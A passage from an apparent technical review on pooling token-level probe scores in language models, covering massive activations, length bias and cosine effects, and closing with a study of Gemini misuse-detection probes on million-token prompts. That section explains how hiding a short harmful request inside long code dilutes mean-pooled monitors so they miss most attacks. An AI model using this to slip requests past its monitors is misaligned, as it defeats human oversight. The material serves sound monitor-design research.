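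Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these entries arise. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so each attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This pushes its hidden state towards a particular direction, and one or two early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify states in that direction. The large entries then stay in the residual stream until blocks near the end cancel them, so they affect the middle layers, from which researchers often take hidden states for scoring. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary items had massive activations when they came first. Full stops and line breaks can go through the same process, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

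To see what this does to a mean, we need the size of such a state. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, report individual entries. In Llama 2 13B, the two largest had magnitudes of 1,264 and 781, against a median of 0.4, and both belonged to the first token. Its norm is therefore at least

$$\sqrt{1264^2 + 781^2} \approx 1486$$

An ordinary token in this model would have a norm of roughly 40, if its 5,120 entries follow a bell curve with the same median magnitude.

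Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, the first token scores $c$, and the others have a mean score of $m$. Including the first token changes the mean by

$$\frac{c - m}{n}$$

The value of $c$ is the norm of the first token's state multiplied by the cosine between that state and the direction. A random direction in 5,120 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.014 with any given state. The table uses a norm of 1,486 and assumes $m = 0$.

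| Cosine | First token's score | Shift in a 50-token mean | Shift in a 500-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 149 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

Under the same bell-curve assumption, ordinary token scores along a random direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. So massive activations can shift a 50-token mean by two-thirds of a standard deviation, even along a direction unrelated to them.

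The shift depends very little on the text's content. Across 100 texts, the largest entry in Llama 2 13B had a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of only 14.6, so the first token's score is nearly constant. For texts of equal length, the shift is also nearly constant and barely changes their ranking. When lengths differ, short texts get a larger shift than long ones.

With max pooling, if the first token scores 21 and no other token comes close, every text gets a pooled score of about 21 and the AUROC falls to roughly chance. If the first token scores −21 instead, it never affects the maximum. Taking the mean of cosines largely avoids the problem, because the first token then has no more weight than any other.

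Massive activations can also distort the direction itself. Suppose a researcher fits a mean difference on whole texts, with 50 tokens in each positive text and 100 in each negative one. If the first token's state has length 1486, it contributes a vector of length 1486/50 ≈ 29.7 to the positive mean and 14.9 to the negative mean. The two vectors point the same way, so the difference contains a component of length 14.9 that comes only from the difference in text length. That component could easily outweigh the one for the property of interest. The direction would also have a much larger cosine with the first token's state, which would make the shifts in scoring larger.

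Leaving out the first token loses little information, because its hidden state cannot contain information about the rest of the text. But this doesn't always remove every token with massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at the first token in Llama 2 13B, but also at the first full stop or line break in Llama 2 7B, and at further delimiters and words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral. Leaving out special tokens may not remove them all either. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B, which doesn't add a dedicated start token, and found that whatever token came first had the massive activations. In plain text without a chat template, that token is an ordinary word. A response mask excludes the first token of the transcript, but it may still include an affected delimiter.

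Norms also depend on how the model was built, so the simplest check is to measure them by position in the model being used. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with an extra normalisation step after each block, which reduced the largest entry from 3,818 to 520. An attention sink is not a reliable sign of large norms. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a change to the attention blocks reduced the largest entry from 1,053 to 125, although the first token still received about 30% of the attention.

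Dropping an affected delimiter loses more information than dropping the first token, since the delimiter's other entries may contain information about the preceding sentence. An alternative is to set the affected entries of $v$ to zero, which keeps the rest of the state in the score. These entries are the same from text to text, and *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists the three main ones for a GPT-2, a Pythia and a Llama model. Changing $v$ leaves the model's massive activations in place, and the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero inside Llama 2 7B, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%.

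### Positions within a generated text

It is less obvious which of the tokens the model writes are informative. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia. The model wrote 128 tokens for each caption, and the researchers took the final-layer hidden state at every token. They used these states to calculate how similar each pair of captions was, and a separate vision model to calculate how similar the corresponding images were. Their alignment measure is 1 when the two sets of similarities match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

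Averaging over all generated tokens gave an alignment of 0.41, while the best single position gave 0.29. Averaging over the prompt gave 0.18, even though the prompt contained the caption. In a separate test, the researchers looked up each caption's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many were also among the corresponding image's ten nearest neighbours. The overlap was 12% for the average over generated tokens, 8% for the average over the caption and 3% for the last generated token.

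The poor result for the last token may not hold for finished replies. The model was in thinking mode, and generation stopped after 128 tokens, partway through its reasoning in the published examples. One example stops just after the word "Now". The last token was therefore an arbitrary cut-off, and may be much less informative than the last token of a finished reply.

The useful information was spread across the generated text. Alignment rose as the text moved from a generic opening through a restatement of the prompt to recalled facts and then a description of the scene. Mixtures of the separate averages for the first, middle and final thirds did better than any third alone, including the middle one. The same pattern appeared for mathematics problems, science questions and protein descriptions. The advantage of mixing disappeared when the captions were paired with the wrong images, which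 suggests that averaging did more than reduce noise.

For prompt tokens, averaging did no better than taking one of the best tokens near the end. Every generated token can draw on the complete prompt, unlike early prompt tokens. The results also depended on which model wrote the text. When Qwen processed text by another model, OLMo3-7B, averaging over more tokens first improved the alignment and then reduced it. Wang and colleagues suggest that OLMo's factual errors, such as placing a Dublin power station in Canada, conflicted with what Qwen had learned. A mask that works for a model's own replies may therefore work less well when the same model scores text from another source.

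These results support averaging over the response when a property is spread across it, but they are only indirect evidence for any one direction. The alignment measure uses all the entries of the hidden states, and a vector with more information overall does not necessarily give a better projection onto a particular $v$. The study also used the final layer, while many directions come from middle layers.

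### The user's tokens and the model's

In a conversation, the mean over all tokens mixes the user's tokens with the assistant's. A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, suggests keeping them apart. They used a conversation from the work on the Assistant Axis, in which a user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious, and traced the projections of the user's and the assistant's tokens separately. They did one run without intervention and one with capping, which pushes a hidden state back towards the Assistant end of the axis whenever its projection falls below a threshold. They applied capping only while the model was generating its own tokens.

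The scores of the assistant's tokens drifted away from the Assistant end without capping but stayed near it with capping. The scores of the user's tokens were nearly identical in the two runs. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that during the user's turns the model uses this axis to represent the user rather than its own current character. A simpler possible explanation is that the scores of the user's tokens depend mostly on the user's words. The experiment covers a single conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary.

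A mean over both speakers would understate the change in the assistant's score. If a share $p$ of the tokens belongs to the assistant and capping raises the assistant's mean score by $d$, the mean over the conversation rises by only $pd$. At $p = 0.8$ this mean still reflects most of the change, but if the user pastes in a long document and $p$ falls to 0.2, it reflects only a fifth. Scoring each speaker separately avoids this, and researchers can still combine the scores later.

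The assistant's earlier character can still affect its later answers even when the score on the user's tokens is unchanged. In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited only the information that later tokens retrieve through attention from the assistant's past tokens. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. The model could evidently draw on its own earlier turns directly, bypassing the user's tokens in between.

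### Fitting on some tokens and scoring others

Another complication with Beckmann and Butlin's user scores is that Lu and colleagues fitted the Assistant Axis on response tokens only, so the fitting did not determine what a score means on a user's token. The same problem arises whenever researchers fit a direction at the last token and then score every token.

A direction $v$ separates two classes well at a given kind of position if the gap between the class means along $v$ is large compared with the spread within each class. For positions of kind $p$, this ratio is

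$$d_p = \frac{v \cdot \Delta\mu_p}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_p v}}$$

where $\Delta\mu_p$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the mean difference and the within-class covariance at those positions. Fitting at the last token makes $v$ suitable for the values there, which can differ from those elsewhere.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the class means differ by $(2, 0)$ at the last token and the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Fitting there gives $v = (1, 0)$ and $d = 2$. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUROC for a single token is 0.92. In the middle of the text, the class means differ by $(0.6, 1.6)$ and the standard deviation is 1.5. Along the same $v$, the ratio of the mean difference to the standard deviation is $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$, and the AUROC falls to 0.61. A direction fitted to the middle tokens would reach 0.79. Part of the loss comes from the mismatch in direction.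 The rest comes mostly from the greater spread and would remain after refitting.

The average score can also differ between positions. Suppose commas score 3 points higher than other tokens in both classes. This raises the mean by a similar amount in any two texts with the same share of commas. The maximum, however, will often come from a comma whatever the text is about, which is one way a last-token direction can lose AUROC when researchers score it by the maximum. Subtracting a separate reference state for each kind of token removes the difference in average score, but it doesn't correct a direction that points the wrong way.

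Using the same mask for fitting and scoring avoids these problems to the extent that the new texts resemble those used for fitting. It also keeps a threshold set on the fitting data meaningful, and if the classifier fails on new texts, researchers can rule out a change of mask as the reason. Bajwa and Poesio apply similar reasoning to steering, which adds a direction to the model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They steer at every token, so they leave out directions fitted only at the last token.

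It can still make sense to use different masks for fitting and scoring, for example when the labels are clear only for part of a text but the application needs scores for all of it. Bajwa and Poesio fitted their high-stakes directions on single user messages, then scored real conversations using system, user and assistant tokens, because any of the three can make a situation high-stakes. AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower on these conversations than on the original kind of data. The wider mask may have contributed, but the conversations were also longer and not synthetic, so we can't tell from this test how much of the drop it caused.

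A researcher may also want to find where in a reply a property appears, which requires scoring every token along one direction, even if that direction was fitted only on the answer words. A monitor may need to predict a bad reply before the model writes it, when the last prompt token is available but the response tokens are not. For that task, researchers can often avoid the mismatch by fitting a new direction at the last prompt token, with labels based on the finished replies. Where refitting isn't practical, scoring a small set of labelled texts with the new mask can at least show whether the old direction still separates the classes. Those texts should also determine the threshold.

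## How does text length change a pooled score?

Two texts can show a property equally strongly and still get different pooled scores because one is longer. The size and direction of the difference depend on the pooling rule. To isolate the effect, suppose that texts differ only in length and that all token scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. (From here on, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, not the function that maps scores into the range from 0 to 1.)

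### Bias and spread as a text grows

The sum of $n$ such scores has an expected value of $nm$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, so longer texts have expected sums further from zero unless $m$ is zero. The mean has an expected value of $m$ at every length, and its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $0.32\sigma$ for ten tokens and $0.03\sigma$ for 1,000. Length therefore doesn't bias the mean, but the mean is much noisier for short texts.

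The maximum tends to rise with text length, because every extra token is another chance of an extreme score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean $m$ for ten tokens, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. For very long texts, it grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which keeps increasing but more and more slowly. With an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the expected maximum would be 1.9, 4.2 and 6.5 standard deviations above the mean at 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens.

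| Rule | Expected pooled score as the text grows | Spread between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $nm$ | Grows |
| Mean | Stays at $m$ | Falls |
| Last token | Stays at $m$ | Stays at $\sigma$ |
| Maximum | $m + 1.54\sigma$, $m + 2.51\sigma$, $m + 3.24\sigma$ at 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens | Falls slowly |
| Mean of the top 10 | $m$, $m + 1.73\sigma$, $m + 2.65\sigma$ at the same lengths | Falls slowly |
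| Maximum of 40-token rolling means | At least $m + 0.24\sigma$, $m + 0.40\sigma$, $m + 0.51\sigma$ at 400, 4,000 and 40,000 tokens | Falls slowly |
| Maximum of a moving average ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Rises like the maximum of scores with a standard deviation of $0.58\sigma$ | Falls slowly |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Rises from $m$ towards $m + \sigma^2/\phi$ | Falls |
| MultiMax | Rises by the sum of the increases in each head's maximum | Depends on how the heads correlate |

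The rolling-mean figures follow from those for the maximum. The mean of 40 scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{40} = 0.16\sigma$, and a 4,000-token text contains 100 non-overlapping windows of that length. Including the overlapping windows can raise the maximum but not lower it. Smoothing therefore reduces the drift with text length in absolute terms but does not remove it.

The softmax-weighted mean $A$ has a ceiling. For normally distributed scores,

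$$\mathbb{E}[A] = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\phi}\left(1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t^2\Big]\right)$$

With one token, that token has all the weight, so the bracket is zero and the expected score is $m$. With many tokens, each weight is small, the sum of their squares is close to zero, and the expected score approaches $m + \sigma^2/\phi$. If $\sigma$ is 1, this limit is 0.2 above the mean at a temperature of 5 and 1.0 above it at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the limit is 10 standard deviations above the mean, which no text of realistic length approaches, so the pooled score grows with length much as the maximum does. With attention weights, if the query scores $q \cdot h_t$ and the token scores are jointly normal, the limit is $m$ plus their covariance. Length therefore has no effect on the expected score when the two are uncorrelated.

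With a fixed threshold, the maximum produces more false positives on long texts, while the mean produces more on short ones. Suppose none of the texts has the property. A threshold of $3\sigma$ above $m$ for the maximum flags 1% of ten-token texts, 13% of 100-token texts and 74% of 1,000-token texts. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% for these lengths would require thresholds of $3.1\sigma$, $3.7\sigma$ and $4.3\sigma$, respectively. A threshold of $0.3\sigma$ above $m$ for the mean flags 17% of ten-token texts but only 0.1% of 100-token texts.

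Length can also produce a high AUROC when the scores carry no signal. Suppose every positive text has 1,000 tokens, every negative text has 100, and all the scores are drawn independently from the same distribution. The highest of the 1,100 scores in a pair of texts is equally likely to be at any token, so it belongs to the longer text with probability 1000/1100. The AUROC is therefore 0.91 for the maximum, but 0.5 for the mean and the last token. When the classes in a test set differ in length, the AUROC for the maximum is hard to interpret without a comparison on texts of equal length.

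### The effective number of tokens

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between scores that are $k$ tokens apart. The variance of the mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho_k\right)$$

The effective number of tokens is the number of independent scores that would give the mean the same variance, which is $n$ divided by the large bracket. In a first-order model, each score depends on earlier ones only through the score just before it, and the correlation is $\rho_k = r^k$. For a long text the bracket is then close to $(1+r)/(1-r)$, so

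$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.8$, the mean of 900 token scores is only as precise as the mean of 100 independent scores. Its standard error (the standard deviation of its random error) is three times as large as it would be if all 900 scores were independent.

Measurements of real hidden states suggest that the first-order model is too optimistic. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) centred and scaled the states at each layer, then averaged the dot product between states a given number of tokens apart. When Gemma 2 9B processed documents from The Pile, a large public text collection, this correlation fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. They attribute the slow decline to abstract features, such as the topic, that stay constant over long stretches of text. Removing the most persistent features from the hidden states lowered the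 correlation significantly, but removing a short-lived feature did not.

If the correlation between scores declines slowly with distance, the effective number of tokens can be much smaller. Suppose $\rho_k = 1/\sqrt{1+k}$. Neighbouring scores then have a correlation of 0.71, lower than the 0.8 in the first-order example, but scores 100 tokens apart still have a correlation of 0.1. As a result, 900 tokens count as about 12 independent tokens, and 90,000 count as only 113. A researcher who estimated $r$ from neighbouring tokens and used the first-order formula would get 154 instead of 12 for the 900-token text.

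Cagnetta and Acevedo's correlation covers the whole hidden state, so it is an average over directions, weighted toward those with more variance. The correlation along a particular $v$ can be higher or lower, so researchers have to measure it on the token scores themselves. Scores for a topic or a character trait are probably more persistent than average.

Part of the measured correlation is also signal. A text about cooking differs from the average text in much the same way from beginning to end, and this counts as correlation if the researcher subtracts the average over all texts. But if $v$ is a direction for cooking, that constant difference is exactly what the pooled score should measure. To find out how precisely one text's score is known, researchers need the correlation of its scores around that text's own mean. If $B$ is the variance of the true means between texts, the variance of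 the pooled scores is

$$B + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\sigma$ now describes variation within a text. More tokens shrink only the second term.

The assumption of equal means and variances is also an idealisation. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that in two language models, the correlation between hidden states depended on their position in the text as well as the distance between them. The number of dimensions needed to describe the states at each position also rose steadily through the text. The previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state. Some of this would arise by chance, since 500 vectors span a sizeable part of a space with a few thousand dimensions, but such a high figure is hard to reconcile with independent tokens. If average token scores also change with position, even the plain mean can depend on length,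 because longer texts contain more late tokens.

The effective number of tokens applies only to the mean. Correlation also slows the growth of the maximum, but by less. At $r = 0.8$, if a token scores three standard deviations above the mean, the next token's expected score is only 2.4 standard deviations above it. Because scores fall back from extremes fairly quickly, a long text has many separate chances to reach a new one. Treating the maximum of 900 correlated scores as the maximum of 100 independent ones would therefore underestimate how often long texts exceed a threshold.

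### Dilution

The mean is a poor rule for finding a short passage in a long text. Take independent scores again and suppose that 20 tokens have an average score $4\sigma$ higher than the rest. They add $80\sigma$ to the total and $80\sigma/n$ to the mean. Since the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the shift in standard errors is

$$\frac{80\sigma/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{80}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The shift in the mean is 5.7 standard errors in a text of 200 tokens, which is easy to detect, but only 0.57 in a text of 20,000 tokens. This is because the shift shrinks faster than the noise as the text grows. If the scores follow the first-order model with $r = 0.8$, the shift is only 1.9 standard errors in the shorter text and 0.19 in the longer one.

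On the same texts, the highest of the 20 elevated tokens scores about $5.9\sigma$ above the ordinary average, whatever the text length. The highest ordinary token scores about $2.7\sigma$ above that average in a 200-token text and $4.0\sigma$ in a 20,000-token text. The gap therefore narrows from about $3.2\sigma$ to $1.9\sigma$, much more slowly than with mean pooling.

| Text length | Shift in the mean, in standard errors | AUROC of the mean | Highest elevated token | Highest ordinary token | AUROC of the maximum |
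|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.7 | Above 0.999 | $5.9\sigma$ | $2.7\sigma$ | Above 0.999 |
| 20,000 | 0.57 | 0.66 | $5.9\sigma$ | $4.0\sigma$ | 0.999 |

These AUROCs compare texts of equal length. A threshold of $3.5\sigma$ for the maximum works well at 200 tokens but would flag nearly every ordinary text of 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues give dilution as a reason to use a maximum in MultiMax.

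The mean works better than the maximum when the signal is weak and spread across the text. If all 1,000 tokens of a text score half a standard deviation ($0.5\sigma$) higher, the mean rises by 15.8 standard errors and separates the classes almost perfectly. The maximum also rises by $0.5\sigma$, but its standard deviation across texts is $0.35\sigma$, which gives an AUROC of about 0.85.

Real data fit only loosely with the expectation that dilution increases max pooling's advantage over mean pooling in longer texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways to detect false claims in long answers from three models, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. At the longer limit, max pooling's advantage grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUROC for Mistral-Nemo and from 2.8 to 4.6 for a 70-billion-parameter model, but fell slightly, from 1.3 to 1.0, for the third model. Mean pooling itself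 improved at the longer limit for two of the three models, so dilution was evidently not the only effect of longer answers. The paper cautions that the prompts and the share of false answers differed between the limits. It also distinguishes its max pooling from methods that pool token scores, so its results are only indirect evidence about the maximum along a direction.

### Why cosines depend on length

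Some researchers average a text's hidden states and report the cosine between that average and a direction, instead of the projection onto the direction. This cosine depends on text length in a way that the mean projection doesn't. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived the effect for the cosine between the averaged hidden states of two texts.

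They write each hidden state as a shared mean vector plus noise, $h_t = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_t$, where the noise is independent between tokens and has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging $n$ states leaves $\mu$ intact and reduces the expected squared length of the noise from $\sigma^2 d$ to $\sigma^2 d/n$. The averages of longer texts therefore lie closer to $\mu$ and to each other. With

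$$c = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

which is the ratio of noise energy to shared-mean energy, the expected cosine between texts of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c/n_1}\,\sqrt{1 + c/n_2}}$$

It rises with both lengths, even though the texts have no content at all.

Mitra and Kumar checked the formula without a language model by generating 200 pairs of random texts with 4,096 dimensions, $\sigma = 1$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert = 10$, so $c$ was about 41. One text in each pair had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and 333. They report that the cosines followed the formula, which gives 0.71 for two 100-token texts and 0.79 for a pair with 100 and 333 tokens. In this test, the cosine is higher when the lengths are less equal. The ratio of the lengths alone does not determine the cosine, since its expected value is 0.20 for two ten-token texts and 0.96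 for two 1,000-token texts.

Mitra and Kumar then analysed real text. Earlier work had reported that code models represent programs in other languages much as they represent Python. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, measured how much closer each language was to Python than to the other languages, and used regression to predict this closeness. The ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's explained 52% to 75% of the variance in closeness in four models. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens in common barely improved the prediction. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for English and French and 33% for English and German.

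Mitra and Kumar repeated the comparisons with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the states of two texts at matched positions without pooling them. In one code model, the three predictors together explained 13% of the variance instead of 72%, and the effect of the length ratio changed sign. For the translations, length explained less than 1%. The results are good evidence that cosines of averages mix length with content, but they don't establish that length made Python look close to other languages. Mitra and Kumar write that Python's short programs inflate its cosines, but in their formula a shorter text lowers the cosine. Solutions of similar length may also have more similar content, and the random vectors cannot rule this out.

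CKA compares two texts, so it can't replace a score along a direction. For a fixed direction, the formula itself is easy to adapt. The direction $v$ has no noise, so only one of the two factors remains:

$$\cos(\bar{h}, v) \approx \frac{v \cdot \mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c/n}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean state of the kind of text in question. The values from the synthetic test give these factors:

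| Tokens | Factor on the cosine | Factor on the mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1 |

The raw mean projection has an expected value of $v \cdot \mu$ at every text length, because the noise averages to zero along $v$. The cosine also divides by the norm of $\bar{h}$. Noise in all 4,096 dimensions raises this norm, which lowers the cosine more for shorter texts. This can reverse a ranking. A ten-token text with a limiting cosine of 0.6 would score about 0.27, while a 100-token text with a limiting cosine of 0.4 would score about 0.34. If tokens are correlated, the effect persists in longer texts, because the noise shrinks with the effective number of tokens rather than the actual number. If 900 tokens count as 100, the cosine is 0.84 times its limiting value instead of 0.98 times.

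*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) averages the hidden states of a response, takes the cosine of that average with an empathy direction, and compares responses written under different personas with those of a neutral one. If a persona leads the model to write shorter responses, its cosines would move towards zero even if the responses were just as empathetic. One simple remedy is to report the raw mean projection alongside the cosine. Another is to take each token's cosine before averaging, which scales every token's contribution by about $1/\sqrt{1+c}$ regardless of the response's length.

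The formula for $c$ conflicts with Mitra and Kumar's further claim that stronger anisotropy makes the length effect larger. Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in a shared direction, which corresponds to a large $\lVert\mu\rVert$ relative to the noise. Because $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is in the denominator of $c$, doubling the shared mean in the synthetic test would reduce $c$ from 41 to about 10 and raise the factor at ten tokens from 0.44 to 0.70, so the cosine along a fixed direction would depend less on length.

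For two texts, the relationship is more complicated. Going from ten tokens each to 1,000 tokens each raises their expected cosine by 0.09 if $c$ is 1, by 0.76 if it is 41, and by 0.09 again if it is 10,000. The claim is therefore right only when the shared mean is very weak to begin with. The paper's derivation starts from the opposite assumption, that $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. (The synthetic vectors don't meet it, with values of 10 and 64.)

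Mitra and Kumar use this mistaken claim to explain why they found almost no length effect for averaged states in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They attribute the result to low anisotropy, which they equate with a small $c$. But in their formula, low anisotropy means a large $c$, so the CLIP result needs another explanation unless $c$ is so large that all the cosines are close to zero.

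### Why did short prompts score higher in *Neural Transparency*?

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) describe a tool that shows people which traits, such as empathy or toxicity, their system prompt is likely to produce in a chatbot. To set the scale for each trait, they had another language model write 50 prompts of one to five sentences that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. Shorter prompts produced scores of larger magnitude, although the content was supposed to be equivalent. They suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but give no figures for the size of the effect.

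However, *Neural Transparency* takes each score from the final token of the system prompt, not from an average over the prompt. The paper's abstract, its definition of the score, and the summary on the MIT Media Lab's website all specify that token. Karny and colleagues did average over tokens to fit the trait directions, but they used tokens from the model's responses, and they scored every prompt with the same directions.

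The explanation would be doubtful even for an average. Averaging over more tokens reduces independent noise but leaves the expected projection at $m$. The average magnitude can fall with length, but only when noise dominates the score. If $m = 0$ and the noise in each token has standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, the expected magnitude of the mean is 0.25 for ten tokens and 0.11 for 50. If $m = 1$, it is almost exactly 1 at both lengths, and scores that track a strongly expressed trait should behave similarly. If the tool had used cosines of averaged states, noise would have made the shorter prompts score lower.

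More likely, the final token's state itself differs between short and long prompts. The last token of a one-sentence prompt directly follows the words that describe the trait, while the last sentence of a five-sentence prompt may be about something else. The attention blocks also form weighted averages over earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1, so the trait words may get a smaller share in a longer prompt. Karny and colleagues may have meant this kind of dilution inside the model. They also found that scores were stable only when prompts consisted of complete, properly punctuated sentences. This fits a last-token score well, because a missing full stop changes which token they score but would barely affect an average over the prompt.

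To help test these explanations, researchers could move the sentence that names the trait from the end of a prompt to the beginning, keeping the length the same. If the score fell, the position of the trait words would affect it independently of length. They could then add neutral sentences before a fixed final sentence to see whether length matters when the ending stays the same. Ratings of the chatbot's replies could show whether the longer prompts really produce a weaker trait, in which case the lower score would be correct.

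### Telling length effects from real change

A property can also change as a text proceeds, and a good pooled score should reflect that change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations, information a model represented as factual at the start could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Information relevant to the conversation could flip, while generic information mostly kept its original representation. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this, because it should have shifted both kinds of information.

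Randomising the order of messages is another way to separate content from position. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) did this in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, a follow-up to the prompt tool. They scored the last token of each user message in simulated 12-turn conversations. Each conversation contained one message written to elicit each end of six traits, and they shuffled the order in ten batches. With an ordinary assistant prompt, messages written to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while those written to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Because each kind of message appeared at different points in the conversation, a steady drift with length is unlikely to have caused these shifts.

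To find out why a pooled score changes with text length, researchers can compare equal-length blocks from the beginning, middle and end of a text. If the average score stays level across the blocks while the maximum over the whole text keeps rising, the rise probably comes from the number of tokens. If the later blocks have higher averages, the token scores themselves have changed. Researchers can also compare the maxima of random sets of 100 tokens from long texts with those of real 100-token texts, although random draws break up the correlation between neighbouring tokens.

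Causal attention allows a more exact test because hidden states cannot depend on later text. Adding 500 neutral tokens after a passage therefore leaves every token score in the passage unchanged. If the scoring mask covers everything, any change in the pooled score comes from counting the extra tokens. Adding the same 500 tokens before the passage, and counting only the passage, keeps the number of scored tokens constant. A change in the pooled score then means that the passage's hidden states have changed, either because of the added text's content or because the passage now comes later. Repeating the test with different neutral texts of the same length helps to distinguish these two causes. If all the texts shift the score by a similar amount, position is the more likely cause.

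## Do pooling rules set on short texts work on very long ones?

Prompts to a deployed model range from a few words to a million tokens, but developers often fit and test probes on short ones because hidden states for long texts take a lot of memory. In their study of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues tested such probes on inputs averaging over 900,000 tokens. Several common pooling rules failed, either by missing most attacks or by flagging too much harmless code.

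### The test on Gemini

The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 longer attack conversations. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, which also consisted only of short prompts. They used the same data to set the threshold, choosing the one that minimised

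$$\frac{50 \times \text{false positive rate} + 5 \times \text{false negative rate}}{55}$$

The heavy weight on false positives reflects the fact that nearly all real traffic is harmless.

The researchers made the long test prompts by adding code from public repositories to ordinary coding requests until each prompt was close to Gemini's length limit. They built the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. There were 812 harmless long prompts. The paper gives conflicting counts for the long attacks, but the reported rates fit a total of 231, so each missed attack raises the miss rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

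| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False positives, short | False positives, long | Weighted error, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 12.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| MultiMax in training and scoring | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% | 7.1% |
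| Rolling attention (ten-token windows) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 1.4% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.2% |

The last column applies the validation formula to the two long-input rates. A detector that never flagged anything would score 9.1%, so by this measure the linear mean and the moving average are both worse than no detector. The six probes perform much more similarly on short prompts, and a developer could not have foreseen the failures from those results.

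The paper's summary error rate combines nine test sets, including adversarial ones, and is lower for the linear mean (6.18%) than for the moving average (8.63%). Averaging the error rates within each type of test set and then applying the weights reproduces these figures. The printed formula instead weights every test set separately, which would give 12.3% for the linear mean and 8.5% for the moving average, reversing the order. Which rule looks better therefore depends on how much a missed attack matters compared with a false alarm.

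### Why the rules fail in opposite directions

The linear mean fails because it dilutes the scores of a short request. A 100-token request is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so the mean almost entirely reflects the surrounding code, which usually scores below the threshold whether or not there is an attack.

Attention can in principle avoid this by giving request tokens more weight, but the score advantage they need grows with the length of the prompt. Suppose 100 request tokens share a prompt with 1,000 ordinary ones. The request gets half of the total weight if its tokens' query scores are 2.3 higher, since $e^{2.3} \approx 10$. With 900,000 ordinary tokens, the same advantage gives the request only 0.1% of the weight, and it would need an advantage of 9.1 to get half. Training on short prompts does not require the probe to learn such a large gap.

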